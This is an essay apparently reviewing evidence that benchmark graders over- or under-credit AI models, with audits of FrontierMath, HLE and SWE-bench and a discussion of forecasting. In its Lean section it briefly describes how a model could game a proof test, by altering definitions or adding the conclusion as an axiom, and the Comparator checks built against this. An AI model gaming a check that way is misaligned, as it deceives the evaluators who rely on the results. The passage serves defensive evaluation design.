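| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's overall lead of about 0.8 points turned into a deficit of about 0.6. Its scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four measures. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for how faithfully the paper followed the idea, so poor execution doesn't seem to be the reason. It is less certain that the AI's ideas ended up worse than the human ones, because the final differences were not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

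The first set of experts therefore gave the AI's ideas more credit than the results supported. This is directly relevant to Manheim's argument because the work was near the limits of the experts' own field. But the experiment covers only one AI system, now old, so it can't show whether experts overrate each new model more than the last. The final scores are also expert opinions, though those experts had seen the experimental results.

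How much experts notice also depends on what they are looking for. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search 50 AI-written research documents for copying. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing work's method or borrowed heavily from one, without giving credit. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. A reviewer who rates a copied document for novelty in the usual way, without searching for its source, could easily give it a high mark.

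Experts can miss mistakes even when warned that there may be some. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that grades teaching videos and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. An expert not objecting to a judgement therefore multiplied the odds that it was right by only about 1.6 (90% / 56%). The experts also seldom revised their own ratings, even when the AI's output was wrong.

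### Weak tests and developers who felt faster

Automatic tests can also give false credit, but experts are usually the ones who expose it. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, from three projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI's approval rates by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing.

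Even with this allowance, the maintainers' approval rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer usually would, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. An earlier METR comparison had a similar result, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model.

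The 2026 study also measured how false credit changed across models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer approval, as sceptics would expect, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero or negative. METR calls the evidence on the trend weak and advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

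However, the maintainers probably rejected some good AI changes, since they rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had once accepted. A yes-or-no verdict can also hide progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the approval rate hardly rose, but many failures were now due only to untidy code rather than failed tests.

People who use AI tools can misjudge how much they benefit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted a time saving of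 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

Here users gave AI false credit because they misjudged their own speed, rather than the quality of an answer. The finding also describes the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. In a later progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models do speed developers up.

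The follow-up counts against a simple version of the sceptics' case. The gain became harder to measure while it was probably growing, because developers relied on AI too much to give it up for a trial. But self-reports remain a poor substitute for a trial. The median respondent to a survey by METR (2026) thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they predicted 2.5 for March 2027. This forecast rests on unchecked judgements, and METR has some doubts about the size of the numbers. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

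### How far the evidence reaches

In each of these experiments, researchers found the false gains by checking them against answers from people without time limits, results from months of research, maintainers' reviews or recorded working times. The experiments therefore show that judged gains can be false, but they don't show that unchecked gains usually are. Nobody can directly measure the false-credit rate on work that nobody can check, and it may be higher or lower than in the experiments. Studies of missed credit have the same limitation, since researchers find hidden ability only where someone rechecks the answers.

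By Bayes's theorem, approval that carries no evidence should leave one's confidence in the work where it was before seeing it, and Kamitani and Shirakawa draw the same conclusion about published findings. That initial confidence need not be low. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, with every step checked by computer. Some of that ability probably carries over to problems without a checker, although models have also produced convincing proofs that turned out to be false. Bowkis and colleagues consider such carry-over one of the two main hopes for training AI on work that people judge badly, but they warn that nobody could confirm it directly on the work itself.

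They also point out that, in most fields, later experiments or practical use expose mistakes that reviewers missed, though this can take a long time. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, despite a lack of evidence for it, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A forecaster who works from the last two years of scores can't wait that long for a correction.

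None of these researchers claims that most unchecked gains are false. Greenblatt makes the most definite claims about current systems, but he still thinks they are improving, just more slowly than they appear to be. Wen and colleagues say apparent improvement "might not be real". Bowkis and colleagues argue that hidden errors could make a dangerous system look safe, which is a reason for caution even if such errors are uncommon.

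Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, holds a milder view. He says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that scored 50% on GPQA to change the economy and society far more than it did. He suspects that benchmarks keep missing something about long, messy real-world work. This could be true even if every mark is deserved, since a system can answer every question on a short-answer science test correctly and still be unable to do a scientist's job. His colleague Greg Burnham thinks people expected too much of the test, which only measured whether a system could answer questions like those in it.

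## The view that grader limits matter little for forecasts

The first two views disagree about which way graders' mistakes push a score, but both assume that forecasters depend on that score. There are three reasons to doubt that they do. Benchmark makers can replace a test that no longer separates the best systems. A curve that seems to flatten on one scale may be straight on another. And forecasters can use measures such as computing power or revenue, which don't seem to involve a grader.

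### Replacing a test that has stopped working

Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI argued in a podcast for replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones. "A saturated benchmark is not a problem," Burnham said, because even if AI solves every task on the day a test comes out, people learn that AI can do tasks of that kind. He expects harder tests to remain possible as long as somebody wants work done that AI still fails at after half a day of trying. He thinks GPQA lasted about two years, even though models that reason step by step arrived in that time. A forecaster who can move to a new test soon after the old one flattens loses only months of measurement.

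Adamczewski likes tests whose makers can raise the difficulty without changing how they grade. In his benchmark MirrorCode, an AI has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy that the AI can run but can't look inside. Grading software checks whether the new version behaves exactly like the original. The originals could range from ten-line utilities to systems with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel. Nobody has to understand the AI's code to grade it, so grading doesn't get less reliable as the tasks grow.

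AI solved many of the early MirrorCode tasks before the benchmark came out. The hardest one it had definitely finished by the time of the podcast was a text converter whose original has about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guessed this would take an engineer without AI several weeks. The best systems still failed on programs of around 100,000 lines, but he thought they would probably succeed with a bigger computing budget.

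MirrorCode also has a grader limit, because it uses the original program as the answer key. A version that fixed one of the original's bugs could lose marks. Adamczewski's idea for a later test avoids this problem. AI would try to speed up widely used software that people have already worked hard to optimise. The test would measure how fast the software runs, and a version faster than any human's would get full credit.

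The survey of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues gives this view some support. Saturation was high in 43% of the tests less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Many replacements therefore saturate quickly, but more than half of the newer tests could still separate the best systems. Expert-compiled tests seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, although the crowdsourced ones were also older. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the tests had secret questions.

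If good tests need experts, the shortage of question writers that Esposito and Zhang describe may become the limit on testing. They argue that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last. They also expect too little investment, because a good test benefits regulators, customers and rival researchers who didn't pay for it. A test maker who captures only a share α of the benefit will stop investing when α times the benefit of a little more work equals its cost, even though that work would still be worthwhile for society.

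Their evidence on scarcity is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. These professionals earned more per hour than in their main jobs, by a premium about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data cover training and evaluation work in general, not writing test questions specifically, and micro1 profits when customers think experts are scarce. Adamczewski agrees that tests will cost more, but he expects their value to rise too, because a team with the only unsaturated test would have something very valuable. Neither side has measured whether the cost or the willingness to pay is growing faster.

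### What a change of scale can explain

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no good y-axis, that is, no scale on which every step up is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* explains that a test's makers choose how many tasks of each difficulty to include, and this choice stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. On FrontierMath, a test of 300 hard mathematics problems, a 20-point jump could reflect a broad improvement or a single new skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems.

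The table shows one invented series of scores on two scales.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0.0 | – |
| 1 | 70% | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 85% | 15 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Progress across the four systems slows down when measured in percentage points and speeds up when measured in log-odds. Both scales rank the systems in the same order, but nobody knows whether equal steps on either scale are equal steps in ability.

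METR's time horizon has the same problem. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if every extra minute counts equally, this one update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. If every doubling counts equally, the update amounted to 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 for the rise from one minute to 293.

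Replacing tests can distort the curve further, because a new test may magnify the same improvement more than the old one did. Suppose one system gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and its successor 98%. Their scores differ by 3 points on single-step tasks, but by 31 points (36% and 67%) on tasks with 20 steps that must all go right. Lewis suspects that a change of this kind explains part of the apparent acceleration of AI in 2024. The acceleration appears both in time horizons and in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. He considers the evidence far from conclusive.

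Changing the scale can't help when a curve is completely flat, because two systems with the same score will still be tied. Close to a grader ceiling, it helps very little. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Systems that are actually correct 99% and 99.9% of the time will score 89.1% and 89.9%. Their true log-odds differ by 2.3, but their measured log-odds differ by only 0.09. A forecaster who knew that the ceiling was exactly 90% could recover the true odds by dividing each score by its distance from the ceiling. A forecaster who guessed 91% would recover only about a quarter of the improvement in log-odds.

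Lewis's argument doesn't apply to claims about when AI first did a named task, because those claims don't need a unit of ability. A forecaster can also predict when a system will reach a particular score. A straight line through the last two scores in the table reaches 99% after another 0.4 years if the scores are plotted in percentage points, or 1.4 years if they are plotted in log-odds. The actual date will show which forecast was closer, so forecasters can choose a scale by its track record. They still need a grader who can tell that AI has done the task. A proof checker can confirm that AI has proved a famous conjecture, but doctors would have to judge whether a treatment plan was better than any doctor's, unless somebody ran a trial.

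### Forecasting from speed-up, revenue and computing power

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Their earlier model relied on time horizons, but it was unclear which time horizon, if any, would be long enough. So they added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies.

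They prefer the uplift method. In its simplest form, it assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

The length of the wait depends on whose estimate of current uplift is used. METR's follow-up trial with software developers, which probably understated the gain, suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey. The wait is 44 months at an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months at an uplift of 4.

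The trial mainly timed people's work, but the survey asked people to grade their own productivity. Kokotajlo thinks that the staff probably exaggerate, and that this affects the doubling time only if they exaggerate more over time. For example, if they always report twice the true value of uplift minus 1, it will still appear to grow at the right rate. But the starting point will be too high, so the forecast will be one doubling time too early.

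Revenue itself seems not to depend on graders, because customers decide what to pay. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* predicts revenue from the ECI, with tenfold growth for every 15 points, so this method still depends on graded benchmarks. A forecaster could instead extrapolate revenue over time without the ECI, and would then only have to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Even then, customers may not pay more for an improvement they can't see.

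Forecasters can also measure the computing power used to train a model without a grader. But better methods let developers get more ability from the same computing power, so forecasters usually use "effective compute", which adjusts for these improvements. To calculate it, they need to know how much computing power different methods take to reach the same level of ability, and they need a test to measure that level.

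Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, "gave basically the same answer, independently". Their agreement is weaker evidence than "independently" suggests, because the same people chose the settings for all three. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but acknowledge they may have been biased towards their existing views.

The most detailed attempt to measure the speed of AI research directly is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main published figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models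 from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

This measure of research speed is therefore built from graded tests, and if graders missed credit, the true speed-up could be larger than the measured one. But the index rose faster in the same year that GPQA Diamond and TheoPhysEval reached their ceilings, which counts against the idea that grader ceilings are flattening the overall trend. The index also led to earlier forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's report as the biggest single reason for bringing theirs forward.

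In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares METR's result with Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better training methods, so if computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires finding better methods two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but benchmark scores and people's impressions of their own speed have different weaknesses, so the rough agreement is some evidence that the speed-up is real.

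### Work that only experts can judge

Burnham and Adamczewski's best examples of replacement tests come from software and mathematics, where programs can check the results. An automatic check may still rely on answers that experts wrote, and FrontierMath's answer key had errors. Outside these fields, replacement tests mostly use the same kinds of grader as the tests they replace. In APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in law, consulting and banking, an AI model grades each answer against a detailed list of points, so a good argument that the list's author didn't foresee may get no credit.

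Human graders for the Remote Labor Index compare an AI's work on real freelance jobs with the human work that the customer accepted, and judge whether the AI's version would probably have satisfied the customer too. This is easy at the moment because most failures are obvious. One AI asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob. Burnham expects the judgements to get harder as the work improves, much as grandmasters in Manheim's imagined history could rank chess programs only while the programs were weak.

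Burnham would like more tests to use judges from existing institutions, as when the Mathematical Olympiad's official judges marked AI solutions. AI could enter short-story contests, for example, or submit papers to academic conferences. The judging would probably be more careful than in most benchmarks, but it would still depend on experts, and some academic fields are already short of reviewers.

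Forecasters who rely on tests that programs can check also have to assume that AI is improving just as fast at other work, which may not be true. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes great ability at software work that is easy to check, while Greenblatt found that work that is hard to check often looked better than it was. If AI is improving more slowly at hard-to-check work, forecasts based on easy-to-check work will be too early for it. If AI is improving equally fast at both, those forecasts will be right even if the scores experts give level off.

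## How much ability faulty answer keys and weak judges have hidden

Manheim's argument holds only if graders miss a lot of good work, and miss more of it as systems improve. Researchers can test part of this by correcting a benchmark's answer key and comparing scores on the old and new versions. In 2026, audits of well-known tests in mathematics, science and programming found that many correct answers had been marked wrong. On one test, some scores rose by more than 35 points after correction.

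### The FrontierMath audit

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had 350 problems before its audit. Tiers 1–3 contained 300, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contained 50 at research level. Mathematicians wrote and vetted them all. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model answers by submitting a short Python program that returns a number or some other mathematical object. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit for reasoning. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it.

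A few faults were already known. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grading of one Tier 4 problem was found to be faulty in January 2026, and regrading gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Another problem had a faulty question, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch AI corrected the wording. A public sample problem also contained a wording mistake, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

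Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, says that early human reviews had found errors in about one in 20 FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before any new scores came out. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original test.

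| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share faulty | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed much the same. The next table gives two OpenAI models' scores on both versions. The old scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and the new ones from a leaderboard that Digital Applied quotes.

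| Model | Problems | Old version | Corrected version | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% | 35.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% | 38.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% | 37.1 points |

GPT-5.5 Pro seemed to fail almost half the problems in Tiers 1–3 on the old version, but it failed about one in eight on the corrected version.

### Do the faults explain the whole rise?

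The formula for the measured score, p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, gives a prediction to compare with these results. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were faulty. Suppose that each fault made the grader reject every correct answer, and that models got no undeserved credit. Then b is 0.427 and a is 0. If GPT-5.5 Pro's true success rate was 87.7%, its old score should have been

87.7% × (1 − 0.427) = 50.3%

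Its old score was 52.4%. The difference is about six of the 290 problems that Epoch AI keeps secret for testing, so it could easily be due to chance. Some of the faults may also have been harmless, like the wrong coefficient in the GPQA question.

With b at 0.427, the old test had a grader ceiling of about 57%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored within five points of it. A perfect system would also have solved the 12% of problems that GPT-5.5 Pro did not, but it would have scored at most five points higher.

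The prediction is less accurate for Tier 4, where 38% of the problems were faulty. It puts the old scores at 48% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 45% for GPT-5.5, but the actual scores were 39.6% and 35.4%. The faults therefore explain about 30 of the 38 points GPT-5.5 Pro gained, and the rest must come from something else.

Chance may explain the nine-point difference, because Tier 4 is small. The old scores covered 48 secret problems, so nine points is four or five problems. On the 41 secret problems that remain, a score of 78% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Reports of the new scores also differ slightly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 about 75% on Tier 4, while Digital Applied gives it 72.5%, a difference of one problem.

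Still, GPT-5.5 Pro must have done better on some unchanged problems. Its old score corresponds to solving 19 of 48 problems, and its new score to solving 32 of 41. Epoch AI had corrected at most 12 of those 41, so the model solved at least 20 unchanged problems, more than its previous total of 19. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the rest, it solved about 23 unchanged ones, at least four more than before.

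Some of this may be luck, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The settings may also have differed. The Decoder reports that the new runs used Epoch AI's standard software and the models' maximum reasoning effort. The old runs may have used less effort. The limit on how much text a model could read and write was the same in both versions, so it doesn't explain the difference.

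Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematics research, fits the prediction much better. It scored 75.6% on the new Tier 4, so the formula predicts an old score of 47%, and its actual old score was 48%. Digital Applied notes that the system's old run didn't have the limits on computing power that other models had. Perhaps the other models gained more because their old runs had too little computing power, but one system is weak evidence for that.

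The formula also explains why correcting so many problems hardly changed the rankings. If the faults affect every model equally, they shrink all scores by the same proportion. In Tiers 1–3, a true gap of 20 points between two models would have appeared as about 11 points, with the same model ahead. The corrected key doesn't seem to cap scores, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the new Tier 4 in September, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

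### Judges that reject equivalent answers

A correct answer key is little use if the grader misjudges whether answers match it. Ballon and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger model judge, starting with Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read the problems twice, edited 647, and set aside 247 that didn't suit grading against a stored answer. The 247 included 115 that asked for a proof, 61 with a picture in the original, and 54 that asked for an estimate.

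A model can lose marks on such problems for a sensible reply. On 28 of the picture problems, GPT-5 correctly said it couldn't answer without the missing picture, and the stronger judge marked it wrong every time. On an estimation problem, GPT-5 gave an answer that would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 in the original contest, but the weaker judge marked it wrong. Another faulty problem had the opposite effect, asking for the smallest positive integer that didn't appear in any problem at a certain 2023 contest. GPT-5 couldn't have worked this out without the contest papers, but it gave the right answer and got credit. Ballon and colleagues take this as a sign that contest material may have leaked into GPT-5's training data.

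Ballon and colleagues used the other 4,181 problems to compare the judges. The weaker was Omni-Judge, a cheap open model that the makers of Omni-MATH trained for the job, and the stronger was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The two disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians checked 100 of these disagreements. In 14 cases the problem or its stored answer was at fault. Excluding those, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements.

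Its most common mistake was misjudging whether two expressions were equal. In one problem, the stored answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. The model's answer was n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The two are equal, but this isn't obvious. The mathematicians confirmed it with help from several AI models.

The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%, yet gave it nearly the same overall score. Omni-Judge must therefore have wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. Comparing only the totals would have made the weaker judge look accurate.

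As the problems got harder, Omni-Judge's scores fell further behind for three of the five models, but went from slightly too low to slightly too high for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The score formula helps to explain the difference. Subtracting the true success rate from the measured score gives

measured score − true success rate = a − p(a + b)

On harder problems p is lower, so a judge with the same error rates will wrongly reject fewer answers and wrongly accept more. Suppose it rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Its score will be about 3 points too low for a model that is right 95% of the time, and about 4 points too high for one that is right 75% of the time. The results for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking are close to this pattern, so they don't show that the judge got worse on hard problems.

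The other three models' scores moved in the opposite direction. If the stronger judge was roughly right, Omni-Judge must have rejected a larger share of their correct answers on the harder problems, or accepted a smaller share of their wrong ones. The first seems more likely, because hard problems often have complicated answers that can be written in many equivalent forms. This is some of the best evidence that missed credit grows with difficulty, although it comes from one weak judge and three models. Unlike on FrontierMath, better grading also changed the ranking here, with Gemini 3 Pro moving into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge.

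But a stronger judge can't make up for a wrong answer key. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, with no number above 3. GPT-5 gave a general condition that also covers other valid pairs, such as 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to treat the key as correct and marked this complete answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for the wrong reasons.

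### Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review every question and its stored answer, and had several models attempt each question eight times. Their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 641 questions unchanged, repaired 1,170, and couldn't settle whether the other 689 were sound.

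Nearly half of the repairs changed only the written explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The remaining 624, a quarter of the exam, changed the question or the stored answer. One repaired item was about a way to speed up text generation, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The stored answer was less than 100%, because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. The method guarantees 100%, so the writer had confused an engineering detail with the theory.

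Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the questions that don't need a picture. The table lists the models by corrected score. The last two columns cover only questions where the repair changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Rise in points | Faulty questions, before | Faulty questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 | 19.0% | 48.9% |
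| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.8 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.3% | 43.3% | 10.0 | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The earlier formula for a flawed key, k(r − m), gives a result close to the actual rise for GPT-5.2. The share of faulty questions, k, is about 25%. The model gets about 52% of them truly right (r) and gives the key's wrong answer on about 14% (m). The formula therefore predicts a rise of 9.5 points, and the actual rise was 10.0.

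For all seven models, r was larger than m, so the faulty key understated their ability. The two best models still got credit on about a fifth of the faulty questions before the repairs. The fault may not have affected the answer in some cases, and in others the model may have made the same mistake as the question's writer.

The faulty key also made models look more overconfident than they were. Zhai and colleagues had each model state its confidence in its answers, then measured the mismatch between that confidence and how often it was right, with 0 as the ideal score. For GPT-5.2, this error on the faulty questions fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. But models helped find the faults and suggest some of the repairs, so the new key may favour answers that models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions.

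OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found overly narrow tests, which are the programming equivalent of a faulty answer key. For instance, a test may require a particular function name that the task description never mentions. The audit concentrated on tasks that models often failed, and tasks that models usually pass are less likely to have such tests, so the error rate it found can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

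On this same benchmark, METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed its tests. So the tests were too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. Correcting only the overly strict tests would have made the scores a worse guide to what maintainers accept.

### Whether better systems lose more

Missed credit was large in these audits, but on Humanity's Last Exam the better models seem to have lost a smaller share of theirs. Dividing each model's rise in score by its corrected score roughly estimates the share of its right answers that the old key rejected, net of any undeserved credit. This share is about 31% for Grok 4.1 and 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the two weakest models, but about 16% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17% for Claude Opus 4.6, the two strongest.

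This is because all seven models did about equally well on the faulty questions after the repairs, but the stronger ones had matched the old key more often. The models all date from 2025 or early 2026, so comparing them can't show how missed credit changes over several years of progress.

Errors would make scores flatten abruptly only if they were mostly on the hardest problems, and FrontierMath shows no sign of that either. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, 38% of the problems were faulty, compared with 43% in the easier tiers. Tier 4 had only 50 problems, so this difference could be chance. Epoch AI did, however, remove 14% of the Tier 4 problems rather than repair them, compared with less than 2% of the others.

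When a test rejects a constant share of right answers, it hides more points for stronger models. LLM Reference lists GPT-5 Pro, a model from October 2025, at 19.5% on the corrected Tier 4. If the old version rejected 38% of right answers, it would have hidden about 7 points of GPT-5 Pro's ability and about 30 points of GPT-5.5 Pro's. It would therefore have shown only 62% of the real improvement between them in points. Anyone forecasting scores on the old test was predicting the effect of its faults as well as the models' progress.

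### The errors that audits can find

The experts who wrote these tests made many mistakes, and models were often right where the experts were wrong. But when somebody pointed out a mistake, other experts could usually confirm it. The mathematicians who checked the judges' disagreements could tell which judge was right, even when they needed help from AI. The audits are therefore good evidence that experts write faulty keys, but much weaker evidence for the more troubling part of Manheim's argument, that experts can't recognise work far better than their own.

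An audit that starts with answers that disagree with the key, as the recheck of TheoPhysEval did, can't find wrong answers that were marked correct. Having experts review every question, as Zhai and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but an expert may make the same mistake as the question writer.

Any cases in which a model was right and experts couldn't tell are most likely among the 689 questions on Humanity's Last Exam that Zhai and colleagues left unsettled. Experts disagreed on some of these questions, and others needed specialist knowledge or reference works that the reviewers didn't have. These doubts were especially common in physics, engineering and the humanities. The repairs were concentrated in subjects where people can reproduce an answer and agree that it is correct.

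The unsettled questions make up 28% of the exam. If a model's true success rate on them were 30 points higher than measured, its overall score would be another 8 points too low, about as much as all the repairs added. If the models had instead been getting credit for repeating the question writers' mistakes, their overall scores could be too high.

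## What mathematics shows when proofs can be checked by computer

Mathematics allows a better test than audits of answer keys, which can't easily show whether AI does work that experts fail to recognise as good. A proof checker such as Lean accepts any correct formal proof, including one that no mathematician could have found, so the grader's ability sets no ceiling. If AI keeps producing harder checked proofs after exam scores have levelled off, the exams have stopped measuring its progress.

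### What Lean decides and what it leaves to people

A person or an AI model using Lean writes a theorem and its proof as code, usually building on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and results. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A model taking a test could try to cheat, for example by changing a definition to make the theorem trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a program called Comparator. It compiles each submission in isolation, requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

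The most extreme case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof. According to its announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers are guaranteed not to accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound.

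Four days later, the result still had no complete human explanation, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). A panel of experts could not have graded this proof by reading it in a reasonable time.

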